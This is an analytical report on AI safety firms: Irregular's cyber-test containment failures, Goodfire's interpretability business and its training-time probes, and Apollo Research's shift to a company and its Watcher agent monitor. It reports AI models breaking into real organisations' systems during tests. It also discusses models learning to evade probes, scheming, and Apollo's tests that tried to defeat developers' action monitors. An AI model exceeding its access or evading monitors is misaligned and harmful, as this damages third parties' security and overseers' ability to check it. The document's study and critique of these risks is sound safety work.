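On 23 July 2026 Anthropic began reviewing the records of its cybersecurity tests and stopped all its cyber evaluations. According to Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, it began the review because one of OpenAI's models had just broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Within another day Anthropic found that Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later.

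Meta and Google later traced similar intrusions to Irregular's tests. In August Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving its Muse Spark model internet access, and said the model had exploited a weakness in another company's system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* quotes Meta as saying it learned of the problem from Irregular. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* adds that, according to Google, the model stopped in all three cases, and that Google made sure the companies knew.

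Irregular says that all four developers' disclosures concerned the same issue. Its staff had left internet access open in tests that the models treated as simulations, and had given a fictional target a name that turned out to belong to a real website. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) argues that the affair is therefore about managing a supplier with a badly configured test environment, rather than about what AI can do, as it would be if four developers had lost control of four models. That is mostly right, though the models still did real damage to other people's security once they had the chance. It also doesn't explain other accidents that summer, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

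Irregular replied that the intrusions were rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's first review found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A person who read a random 1 percent of the records would have had about a 6 percent chance of seeing any of the six. Automated searches can miss cases too. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had overlooked. It would have been much easier to check beforehand whether staff could reach the internet from inside a test environment that was supposed to be sealed off.

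Irregular disabled the affected test, reviewed its records and promised more human checks, clearer agreements with customers about how each test is set up, and a public paper on good practice. It also formed an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), the company cut off all internet access until it had a new process.

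Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* quotes him as saying the company had solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". He must have meant the day someone noticed it, since the intrusions went back to at least May. Bloomberg also noted that he had disclosed few technical details, even in an 11,000-word post in August. Irregular's own account is more informative, but the company withheld it until all the customers involved had spoken publicly.

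Specialists disagreed about how excusable the mistake was. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, a rival testing company, thought that even firms following every best practice probably needed new ones. Irregular concedes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, though Fredrikson may be right that firms will need new practices in the years ahead.

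### What the paying market did and did not secure

Paying customers gave Irregular the revenue and standing to build a specialised team, and investors funded its expansion. That capacity is valuable, and few developers would want to rely only on their own staff to judge their models. Anthropic, one of Irregular's customers, found the fault, but looked for it only after an unrelated accident at a competitor. In the meantime, Irregular continued its ordinary work for customers and published an assessment of Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July.

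The argument that customers provide useful feedback has a serious gap. Irregular's customers are among the most expert buyers of AI testing in the world, and they could judge whether its reports were useful. They were apparently much worse at noticing that its tests were unsafe, because a report looks the same whether or not the test environment was properly sealed. The customers may be partly responsible. Irregular told Globes that an unusual setup in the customers' software had contributed to the problem, and OpenAI described a misunderstanding between the two companies.

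Customers also pay for speed. A developer waiting to release a model benefits directly from a result in two or three days, while much of the benefit of another day's safety checks goes to strangers whose systems the model might otherwise enter. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality. A tester that cares about its reputation will take some account of it, as will a customer that fears bad publicity, but neither has to bear the full cost. Sharing a supplier made matters worse, because one mistake affected the tests of four developers at once. (A tester may also go easy on the developer that pays it. That is a separate problem, and nobody has suggested that it caused these failures.)

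Irregular has suffered little visible commercial harm since the scandal. In Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026), its technology chief, Omer Nevo, said that it had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. He also said that Google and OpenAI had become clients over the past year, but this is poor evidence about the scandal's effect, because Irregular had tested GPT-5 by August 2025 and Google was using the company by May 2026. The planned funding round would be better evidence if it closes at the reported price. Customers may have decided that the fault was easy to fix and the tests were otherwise good. They may also have had few alternatives, since testers with the same experience and access are scarce.

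Irregular's being a company does not explain all of this. The British government's AI Security Institute, which has no investors and sells nothing to developers, also lost control of tests that summer after deliberately giving models internet access. But its own security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and OpenAI says the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. Irregular's problem went unnoticed for more than two months, until a customer found it.

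Irregular could start monitoring its tests in the same way without changing who owns it. A permanent ban on internet access would be simpler, but Lahav and the institute argue that some tests need controlled access to be realistic. More monitoring and human review will make each test slower and more expensive, and the customers who would have to pay are used to getting results within 72 hours.

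## Goodfire: a company built on interpretability research

In December 2023 Eric Ho posted eleven business ideas on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. He had recently left RippleMatch, a recruiting company he co-founded, because he was worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Six months later he founded Goodfire in San Francisco with Dan Balsam, RippleMatch's first engineer, and Tom McGrath, who had started the interpretability team at DeepMind. They built the company around the tenth idea on Ho's list, interpretability software. Goodfire sells ways to examine a model's internal workings, unlike Irregular, which tests models from the outside.

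### Ho's list and the company that followed

In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (2023), Ho guessed that companies would eventually spend about 5 to 9 percent of their AI budgets on risk and compliance, as he thought they did in finance and cybersecurity. He thought a startup could begin with safety problems that customers already had, which would put it in a good position to work on long-term risks later. Most of his ideas were for testing, auditing, monitoring or securing AI systems. He expected interpretability software to appeal to researchers and to companies that had to explain their models' decisions, which regulators might one day require. He imagined an open-source package with paid support, but warned that the science was at an early stage.

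Goodfire followed some of this advice. It is a public benefit corporation, the form Ho recommended. He thought anything more unusual would put investors off after the recent "OpenAI debacle", in which OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and then took him back. Goodfire also took up his idea of monitoring models in use. But it has come to rely more on hosted software and close work with selected customers than on open-source packages, and scientific discovery, one of its two main lines of business, was not on his list.

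Ho told founders to make money, as far as possible, in ways that served their mission. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, warned in reply about mission drift. A company that sells a product to pay for safety research may move its best people to the product, and one that tests the most advanced models may start serving the many customers with less advanced ones. Hobbhahn wrote that each step is easy to justify at the time, and that meanwhile the company hires people who only want to ship products and takes on investors attracted by the product. Another commenter answered that people could do better alignment work without worrying about profits, but only if someone else funded it.

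Interpretability seems to reduce the first danger, because Goodfire's product and research depend on the same methods. It does much less to reduce the second, because a method for reading a model's internal activity works on a genetics model as well as on a chatbot. Goodfire could therefore stay an interpretability company while spending most of its time on models that pose little risk.

### From a developer tool to scientific partnerships

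Goodfire announced its first $7 million in funding, a seed round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, on 15 August 2024. Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons and Juniper Ventures also invested, among others. Deng (2024) wrote in *Goodfire raises $7M seed* that the company would use the money to hire engineers and researchers and improve its technology.

The first product, Ember, came out that December. It let programmers access the internal activity of openly available models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, over the internet. Ember used sparse autoencoders, the method Conjecture's researchers had worked on, to divide a model's activity into features that a person could label. A programmer could look for a feature related to formal language, for example, and strengthen or weaken it to change how the model wrote. In January 2025 the company released the autoencoders publicly and announced them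 in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

Menlo Ventures led the next round, which raised $50 million in April 2025. The money was for more research and for developing Ember with customers, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Lightspeed, B Capital and Anthropic also took part, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this kind of research one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable. Anthropic invested $1 million, its first direct investment in another startup, according to a report by The Information that the Chinese news site IT之家 summarised in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. That was 2 percent of the round, so the investment was worth more to Goodfire as an endorsement than as funding.

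By then Goodfire was also working with scientists. The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, used its tools to look for biological concepts in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Partnerships in materials science and genomic medicine followed in the summer of 2025. The reasoning is that a model may predict something better than any expert because it has learned a pattern nobody has described. If researchers can find the part of the model that responds to it, they can try to measure the pattern directly. McGrath had worked on an earlier example at DeepMind, where researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster.

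Goodfire's best-known result so far concerns Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire examined a model that the company Prima Mente had trained on epigenetic data, which records chemical changes that affect how genes behave. In January 2026, Goodfire announced that it had found a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs of the disease. It calls this the first major finding in natural science to come from studying the inner workings of a large AI model. Doctors would need to see the markers work in new groups of patients before relying on them.

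Goodfire announced its third round on 5 February 2026. It raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, bringing the total from the three rounds to $207 million. B Capital led the round, and the new investors included DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) lists the planned uses as research, the next version of the main product, and partnerships in life sciences and AI agents. The sum in its headline is wrong, but the article's text gives the correct figure.

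### What Goodfire sells now

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the announcement of that third round, describes a platform that the company uses for its own research and also sets up for customers. The platform is for scientific discovery and what the company calls intentional design, which covers training models, correcting them and monitoring them in use. Goodfire names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute as partners, and offers to build custom models for a few organisations.

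The Japanese internet company Rakuten uses Goodfire's monitoring methods to find personal data in text in several languages, according to Web Directions' *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a summary of an interview with two Goodfire employees. A probe is a small program that uses the internal activity a model has already produced to estimate whether, for example, the current word belongs to somebody's address. Using probes saves Rakuten from paying to run a second language model on all the text. The two employees told the podcast Latent Space that probes add almost no delay, and that on some detection tasks a probe that reads the raw activity works better than sparse autoencoders, the basis of Goodfire's first product.

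Goodfire has a limited advantage over other monitoring companies. Ho warned in 2023 that this market was crowded, with several startups that had each raised $50 million to $100 million. Those companies could monitor a model's inputs and outputs. Goodfire can also use the model's internal activity, but only if the customer has access to it, and a business that rents a closed model from OpenAI or Google usually doesn't. The developers of closed models have access, but they can build probes themselves. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its researchers got the best accuracy for the money by combining probes with a language model that acted as a second judge, and Google now uses probes in the public version of Gemini. This leaves Goodfire with customers who run or adapt open models and have no interpretability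 team of their own.

Goodfire has since added Silico, an AI agent that helps with machine-learning research. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Balsam, gives Silico's price as $1,000 a month. Ten thousand subscriptions would bring in $120 million a year, about a tenth of the company's February valuation. Goodfire has not said how many subscriptions it has sold, and none of its three funding announcements includes a revenue figure. Its named customers show that serious organisations find the work useful, but it is unclear whether they pay enough to support the company's valuation.

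### Using interpretability to steer training

Goodfire's most disputed idea is to use interpretability while a model is being trained. Ho mentioned this goal in July 2025 in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, citing a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before its release that something was off, and Ho thought better tools might have let them trace that feeling to a cause. McGrath set out a much larger plan in February 2026 in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*.

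He starts from the premise that developers have little control over what a model learns from an example. In his illustration, a model trains on correct solutions to maths problems, all written in the voice of a pirate. It gets better at maths and starts to talk like a pirate. The developer might notice only after training, and would then have to change the data and try again.

Training works by calculating a gradient, which shows how small changes inside the model would affect its performance on an example. Goodfire breaks the gradient down by feature. For each feature *i* it calculates a score:

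score(*i*) = average over *t* of [ *a*(*i*,*t*) × ( *d*(*i*) · *g*(*t*) ) ]

The sum is over *t*, the words or word fragments in the example. At each one, *a* is how active the feature is, *d* is the feature's direction in the model's internal activity, and *g* is the gradient. The dot is the inner product, which is large when the two directions are closely aligned. A high score for the pirate feature means that training on this example would considerably change how much the model talks like a pirate. An instruction such as "stop talking like a pirate" could then be used to choose which changes to leave out of training. McGrath imagines that another AI system might one day make these choices for every example, using a written set of principles.

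Deleting the pirate part of the gradient does not work, because pirate talk still helps the model match the training data, so the model learns to represent it another way. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that remove the training pressure to learn the trait. It calls this approach "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient. McGrath cites preventative steering as one inspiration. This method artificially adds the unwanted trait to the model's activity during training, so that learning the trait does less to improve the model's fit to the data. McGrath says the company's current techniques work on relatively simple behaviour and that far more difficult problems remain.

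### The objection

The critics accept that developers need more control over training, but they worry about losing a way to check the result. The forum post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* connects the plan with what AI safety researchers call "the most forbidden technique", training a model against the tool that people use to inspect it.

Suppose a model lies in 10 percent of its answers and a probe catches nine lies out of ten, flagging 9 percent of the answers. The developer penalises the model for every flagged answer, and after training the probe flags none. The model may have stopped lying, or it may have kept the lies the probe always missed and learned to tell the others in a way the probe can't detect. The probe flags nothing in either case, so the developer can no longer use it to tell which happened. A detector that wasn't used in training could still help, which is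 why many safety researchers want to reserve interpretability for testing models after training.

The post left open whether the objection applies to Goodfire, because choosing among parts of a gradient is different from punishing a model for bad thoughts. A commenter replied that the difference would matter only if researchers could identify and correctly interpret every part. Otherwise, the pressure would move to the parts they don't understand. This seems right for behaviour that the data strongly reward, but less convincing where the model has an easy, acceptable alternative, such as solving the maths problem in plain English.

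### What the evidence shows

Goodfire's main evidence is an experiment on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. Its researchers trained a probe to detect hallucinations and used its results as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give those that score well. They ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, rather than on the model being trained, while the copy processed the new model's answers. Goodfire reported that hallucinations fell by half. McGrath adds that the method kept working over billions of tokens, or word fragments, of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

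The frozen copy removes the most obvious way to cheat, because the new model can change the text it writes but not the internal activity that the probe reads. This also makes the experiment an easier case than the one critics fear most, since the probe in effect grades the finished answer from outside. It is also easier because people can often check factual claims against other sources. A model that hides its intentions would be much harder to catch, and the experiment does not show whether the same method would make such a model honest or merely more careful.

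Much of the reduction by half came from intervening while the model was writing, rather than from training, according to Rosa Del Mar's (2026) notes on an interview with Goodfire. When the probe detected a likely error, the system inserted text that prompted the model to check its work. This is useful to customers and raises little of the critics' concern, but it makes the headline result weaker evidence about training than it seems. Goodfire's later work on faulty training data also gives only modest support for steering. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that the company's researchers found that removing bad examples and adjusting rewards had roughly the same benefits and did about the same unintended damage. They have since tried to block a single unwanted feature during reinforcement learning instead of throwing away the whole attempt.

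Some evidence also supports the critics. McGrath concedes that simple versions of training against a probe do teach the model to fool it. In an outside study mentioned in the interview notes, models began to evade a probe almost immediately when the researchers let the gradient pass through it. The gradient specifies exactly how to change the model's internal activity to escape detection, while a reward only indicates that one answer did better than another. That suggests Goodfire chose the safer design. However, one of its critics expected rewards to be the riskier choice in the long run. He argued that a gradient might defeat only the probe it passes through, while a model that learns from rewards might find ways of thinking that escape many probes at once. Neither prediction has enough evidence yet.

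### Should anyone do this research?

A researcher at Google DeepMind defended the work in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He wrote that all training optimises for an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that nobody has shown that internal measures are always worse than external ones. Some goals may be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as that it should not behave well only because it knows it is being watched. He also doubted that interpretability was reliable enough to serve as a final check, since he knew of no lie detector for AI that he would trust. He was more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model changes, because these might eventually produce a model that no probe could read.

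One commenter agreed that these were questions for experiments but doubted that developers would wait for the answers. A developer would probably use a technique that appeared to stop a model from cheating at its tasks if nobody had proved that it damaged other checks. The DeepMind researcher answered that outsiders could look for the damage themselves and that this should be a priority. His answer justifies the research, but selling the technique is still a concern because a company with paying customers has less reason to look hard for a hidden flaw.

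Goodfire proposes using sparse autoencoders and similar tools during training, where methods must be fast enough to run on every example, and keeping slower, more thorough tools for a final test. McGrath admits that the proposal is untested and that tools built on the same assumptions might fail together. In a forum discussion after his essay appeared, he said he would support using these techniques on a potentially dangerous model only if someone found a strong solution to this problem. He also wrote in the essay that Goodfire is not trying to build AI that improves itself into superintelligence.

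These limits are sensible, but so far only the company enforces them. A critic in the same discussion said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath declined to discuss the details. He said that the standard paperwork no longer included such terms and accepted that the matter gave people a reason to distrust the company. If former employees cannot speak freely about problems, outsiders have to rely more on what Goodfire chooses to publish.

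### OpenAI's reported approach

In the same argument, one critic could not see how investors expected to justify a valuation above a billion dollars unless Goodfire helped the largest developers train their models. McGrath thought those developers would make terrible customers for training methods because there were only a few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and any of them could learn the technique and then do without Goodfire. He was more open to selling them monitoring. The DeepMind researcher largely agreed, and guessed that a developer would pay no more than about $25 million for a training method before deciding to rediscover it on its own. The critic replied that one of those developers usually ends up buying a company like this.

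On 16 November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. According to the article, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had joined Goodfire.

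The other details come from IT之家's account of The Information's reporting, which relied on unnamed sources. A senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making another commercial arrangement. The companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Their view differs quite a bit from McGrath's in the earlier discussion, although he was talking mainly about training methods. Goodfire has since agreed to place researchers inside OpenAI to monitor training.

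A sale at $5 billion would have been very profitable for investors. If the February valuation included the new money, the investors in that round bought 12 percent of the company for $150 million. At $5 billion, that stake would have been worth $600 million, four times what they had paid months before. Earlier investors, who presumably bought at lower valuations, would have done better. But a fund that wanted ten times its money from the February round would need a price of $12.5 billion, so refusing the offer did not necessarily mean putting research ahead of profit. Goodfire's directors could also have considered its public benefit, but the reported reason for staying independent was commercial.

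Even a twentyfold gain on Anthropic's $1 million would have come to only $20 million, while OpenAI, its main competitor, would have acquired one of the few specialised interpretability teams outside the large developers. Anthropic, Google and other rivals would also have had good reason to stop buying from Goodfire, because its methods require access to a model's internal activity, and sometimes to the training process, which no developer would willingly show to an OpenAI subsidiary. A buyer at this price may have been paying as much for the people, and for priority access to their time, as for any technique. This would help explain why the reported offer was two hundred times the DeepMind researcher's guess at a method's value.

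The effect on open research is harder to predict. Anyone who had downloaded Goodfire's tools for Llama could have kept using them, and OpenAI could have given the team access to models that outsiders rarely see. But OpenAI would have decided what the team studied next and what it published, and few developers would release a method that gave them a lead. According to the summary of an interview with Ho in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, independent research across several laboratories speeds up progress. A sale would have made that kind of research much harder for Goodfire. But an independent company that hopes to sell its methods to several developers also has reasons to keep the best ones private.

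## Apollo Research and Luthien: from nonprofit to company

Goodfire was a company from the start, but Apollo Research spent more than two and a half years as a nonprofit before it announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a PBC. Apollo, based in London, studies scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Luthien, a younger and smaller group, announced the same change soon after.

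### What Apollo did on grants

Apollo Research launched in May 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts donations for a new project and usually runs its payroll and accounts. This lets the project start work without first registering as a charity. Apollo's sponsor was the American charity Rethink Priorities. Donors gave their money to Rethink Priorities, which assigned all of it to Apollo, so Apollo could promise American donors a tax deduction. Rethink Priorities sponsored seven such projects in 2023, with an operations team of five.

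Apollo's founders had not yet chosen a permanent legal form. They wrote that philanthropic or public money would ideally pay for everything, because trying to maximize profits from audits would create "obvious perverse incentives". They would consider a public benefit corporation (PBC), depending on how much philanthropic money they could find and whether they had a product that both sold and made AI safer. They estimated that they were $1.4 million short for the first year.

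Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 that June, and its *Apollo Research — General Support* records a later grant of $2,178,700. In a 2023 funding request, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Apollo Research put the cost of one technical employee at $150,000 to $250,000 a year. The first grant could therefore pay for six to ten technical employees for a year.

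Apollo got results quickly. For the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, it built a demonstration of a language model that deceived its users under pressure (Apollo Research, 2024). A year later, Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release and reported that several leading models were capable of scheming. It was also working with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI institute, and earned some income from contracts with governments and AI developers. Apollo Research says that in 2025 it ran evaluations for all the major laboratories. That September, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) presented joint work with Apollo, including an early method for making models scheme less.

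Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) gives an average runway of nine months, only three more than the group's own minimum. Apollo's leaders spent a lot of time on fundraising that they would rather have spent on research and management. They described their salaries as uncompetitive and were still looking for donors who would commit at least a million dollars on a recurring basis.

They also wanted a large funder to help Apollo become a centre for interpretability research outside the big AI developers. Lee Sharkey, formerly of Conjecture, led Apollo's interpretability team. By July 2026, Apollo's staff page listed neither Sharkey nor an interpretability team. It is unclear whether a lack of money was the reason.

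### Three reasons for the change

In its announcement, Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit. It also said that safety research had to grow much larger, which would be easier as a public benefit corporation. Apollo expected AI safety to become a big market and wanted to help shape it.

The argument about demand is only partly convincing. Apollo's existing customers were a handful of AI developers and some governments, and it had been able to charge them as a nonprofit. But a nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it would find it much harder to spend millions of dollars on a product for ordinary businesses before any of them had paid. The argument therefore applies more to the product Apollo planned to build than to the evaluations it was known for.

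Apollo's record supports the argument about scale better. Its two grants from Open Philanthropy totalled about $3.7 million. Marius Hobbhahn, its chief executive, expected that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. Even the lower figure is 2.7 times the grant total. But Apollo said it had raised money from investors to develop its product, so research would grow only if the product made a profit, donors gave more, or investors agreed to fund research too.

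The third reason is a forecast that can't be tested against Apollo's years on grants. Hobbhahn compares AI safety with IT security, which he puts at 5 to 10 percent of the IT market. Eric Ho guessed a similar figure for risk and compliance before he founded Goodfire. But if they are right, Apollo will have plenty of competition from security firms such as HiddenLayer.

### How the conversion worked

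Apollo could not simply call itself a company, because its donation-funded research belonged to a nonprofit. An American charity must use its assets for its charitable purpose and may not let the people who run it profit from them. If the same people run the company that buys those assets, they benefit from a low price.

Suppose a charity's unpublished software is worth $3 million, and a company owned by the charity's managers buys it for $1 million. Donors' money has then made the company's owners $2 million richer, which American tax law calls an excess benefit. The buyer must pay the charity the missing $2 million, plus a 25 percent tax on that amount ($500,000), which rises to 200 percent if the buyer doesn't correct the deal in time. The charity can also lose its tax exemption. The law requires a fair price but not an appraisal, though an independent valuation is the obvious way to prove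 that the price was fair.

Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the new company paid the nonprofit the assessed amount. The announcement gives neither the price nor the name of the firm. Anyone can read Apollo's published papers, so they can't have been worth much to a buyer, and the price probably depended on private code and tests. Much of Apollo's value comes from things the nonprofit didn't own, notably its staff, who could have resigned and started a company anyway.

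The venture firm 50Y led the seed round. The other investors included Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and Juniper Ventures, which had also backed Goodfire. Apollo said that investors had offered more money than it wanted to take and that they understood its mission. It did not announce the amount or the valuation, so outsiders cannot work out how large Apollo must become to satisfy its investors.

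Apollo promised a product team separate from research, but its *Apollo Update May 2026* describes a monitoring team whose research and product halves "feed into each other", alongside a separate team for research on scheming. Linking research and product seems sensible for monitoring, where researchers can learn from real failures. But it does little to protect the monitoring researchers' own agenda, because customers' problems reach them directly.

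Philanthropy still pays for some of the governance work and research. A PBC can accept a grant, but it can't offer donors the tax deduction that Apollo's sponsor provided. Even so, the governance team planned to open an office in Washington in June 2026 and was advising governments on how people might lose control of AI systems.

The nonprofit's future is unsettled. Apollo says the nonprofit will spend its remaining money on the same mission, for example by supporting the science of scheming or other people's work on evaluations. That money should include what the company paid for the intellectual property. Apollo says it had told foundations since 2023 that it might become a PBC, so donors had fair warning. Still, a donor who gave to a nonprofit for lack of a better option might have preferred to own shares.

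### One mission director on a board of three

Apollo reserves one of the three seats on its board for a mission director, who must be independent of the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would handle very advanced AI responsibly. If the board grows to six, the sixth seat will also go to a mission director.

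The other two directors can outvote him on ordinary matters. As a director, he can normally see the company's records, question its managers and put his objections in the minutes. If Apollo is registered in Delaware, he can also insist on a meeting, because a Delaware board can act without one only if every director consents. He could resign publicly, and people would notice because of how he left OpenAI, but he can do that only once, and his duty of confidentiality might limit what he could say.

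Kokotajlo's influence depends heavily on who the other two directors are, and Apollo's staff page listed only him as a director in July 2026. If the others are a founder and an investor, his vote decides the matter whenever they disagree, perhaps over whether to sell the company. If both are executives, they will probably agree on most things, and he will have to persuade one of them when he disagrees.

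The plan for a larger board leaves a gap, because a mission director's share of the vote would fall from a third now to a quarter on a board of four and a fifth on a board of five. The mission directors' share would return to a third only with the sixth seat, when there would be two of them. Those two could block a proposal with the support of one colleague, since a tied vote fails, but they would need two colleagues to pass one.

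Apollo says the directors' mandate "enables them to prioritize mission over other considerations", which permits them to do so but doesn't require it. Apollo doesn't say in the announcement who chooses the directors, who can dismiss them, or whether they can veto a sale or a change to the charter. Under Delaware's usual rule, holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director without giving a reason. If that rule applies to Kokotajlo, the people he might need to oppose could replace him. Apollo said it was still working on further safeguards, so it may have closed some of these gaps in private agreements.

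Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also sets rules about money from the companies Apollo tests. It says that Apollo generally charges the market rate but refuses any payment that depends on the result. Apollo also turns down investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so it could not accept an investment from Anthropic the way Goodfire did. These rules are useful, but they don't address a conflict created by Apollo's product. Apollo tests the models behind the coding agents Claude Code and Codex and sells businesses a tool for catching those agents' mistakes, so poor test results should make the tool easier to sell.

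### Hobbhahn's case for "AGI safety products"

Hobbhahn published a personal essay, *The case for AGI safety products*, alongside the announcement. He defines an AGI safety product as one that makes a profit and makes advanced AI meaningfully safer. He uses "AGI" to mean systems that could carry out safety research projects that would take a human expert six months or more. He thinks a mission-driven company makes sense only if customers' demands push it towards reducing extreme risks, and he calls the idea actively bad if they push it elsewhere.

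His argument therefore depends on how much of what a company learns from today's customers will apply to more powerful AI. He expects AGI to come from a version of current methods, so tools for monitoring today's agents should help with later ones. He also thinks some ordinary problems overlap with the extreme ones. For instance, controls that stop a dishonest employee from reaching sensitive files should also hinder an AI working against its owner. A company can test its methods on thousands of common failures and then apply them to the rare, dangerous ones. He concedes that anyone who thinks safety depends mainly on theoretical progress should reject the argument.

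Monitoring is Hobbhahn's best example, since many businesses will want to monitor their agents. But a scheming model would try to hide its actions, unlike an agent that carelessly deletes a database. The same software could record both, but a high success rate on careless agents is little evidence of how often it would catch a model that was trying to evade it. Hobbhahn admits that his view of monitoring "has not yet been verified in practice".

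He also gives three reasons for not leaving the work to ordinary companies. The market for protection against future AI is still mostly hypothetical, the people who understand the problem best work at nonprofits and AI developers, and extreme risks require a company to prepare before customers are harmed. His argument is more persuasive for scheming than for leaked passwords, which security firms already have good reason to prevent.

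Hobbhahn acknowledges that a company might begin by selling safety tests to AI developers, then find that they pay more for capability tests or environments for training models. It might also drift towards business customers whose problems have nothing to do with AGI. He worries about motivated reasoning, because a manager can nearly always argue that a profitable distraction will fund more safety work later. He thinks most theory and governance research belongs in nonprofits or in teams without pressure to make money.

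Apollo planned to start with companies at the forefront of building or using agents, then adapt its tools for a broader market. Selling to the broader market may fund the work with those first companies, but it is uncomfortably close to the drift he had warned Ho about in 2023.

One commenter on the essay thought founders should worry less about this. Successful startups often change direction, the commenter argued, so a company could sell whatever worked, then return to safety with more money and a bigger team. Hobbhahn distrusts this reasoning. Another commenter asked whether a "safety monitor" might really be a tool for making AI more reliable and therefore more profitable, which a developer's own product staff could build just as well. Someone on Apollo's side replied that monitors would probably make commercial AI more effective but were unlikely to advance the most powerful models.

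The same commenter said that a monitor could find many real examples of misaligned behaviour, which researchers badly need, but that those examples might contain a customer's private code. Apollo would then learn from them while other researchers could not.

### What Apollo has released since

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s product vision* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, describes a tool that searches millions of records of agents' work and ranks the most worrying ones. The company already had a basic version. In the long run, it hopes to build something like institutions for organisations of AI agents, with ways to settle disagreements and stop agents from benefiting from hiding their failures.

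Apollo Research introduced its first product, Watcher, on 17 February in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), an announcement with the networking company Tailscale. By May, Watcher had two parts. Watcher Analyze examines an agent's current and past work, while Watcher Live blocks dangerous actions as they happen or steers the agent back to its task. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* says the tool catches 93 percent of serious failures, wrongly flags fewer than 1 percent of harmless actions, and adds 3 to 5 percent to the cost of running an agent.

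These are the company's own figures, and what they mean in practice depends on how rare serious failures are. If a firm's agents take 10,000 actions in a day and ten are dangerous, Watcher Live would catch about nine of the ten and could wrongly flag up to 100 harmless actions. Checking those false alarms is worthwhile if the alternative is a deleted database, but engineers who get up to eleven false alarms for each real one may start to ignore them all.

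Customers seem to be interested. Apollo Research says in a recruitment post that many organisations use Watcher, and in December 2026 it claimed to monitor "trillions of agent tokens a month" for fast-growing technology firms and multinationals. That could mean many customers or a few very heavy users. If each engineer's agents process 100 million tokens a month, 2 trillion tokens would correspond to 20,000 engineers. At a billion tokens each, it would be 2,000. Neither number shows how much customers pay.

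Apollo has published monitoring research that competitors can use. In July 2026 it compared how well 16 language models could judge the seriousness of coding agents' failures. It also tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to decide whether their own coding agents may take an action. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* says that OpenAI is working with Apollo to fix the weaknesses it found. Apollo now wants to do most such testing inside AI developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that in November OpenAI named Apollo as one of four outside evaluators with deep access to its models and systems.

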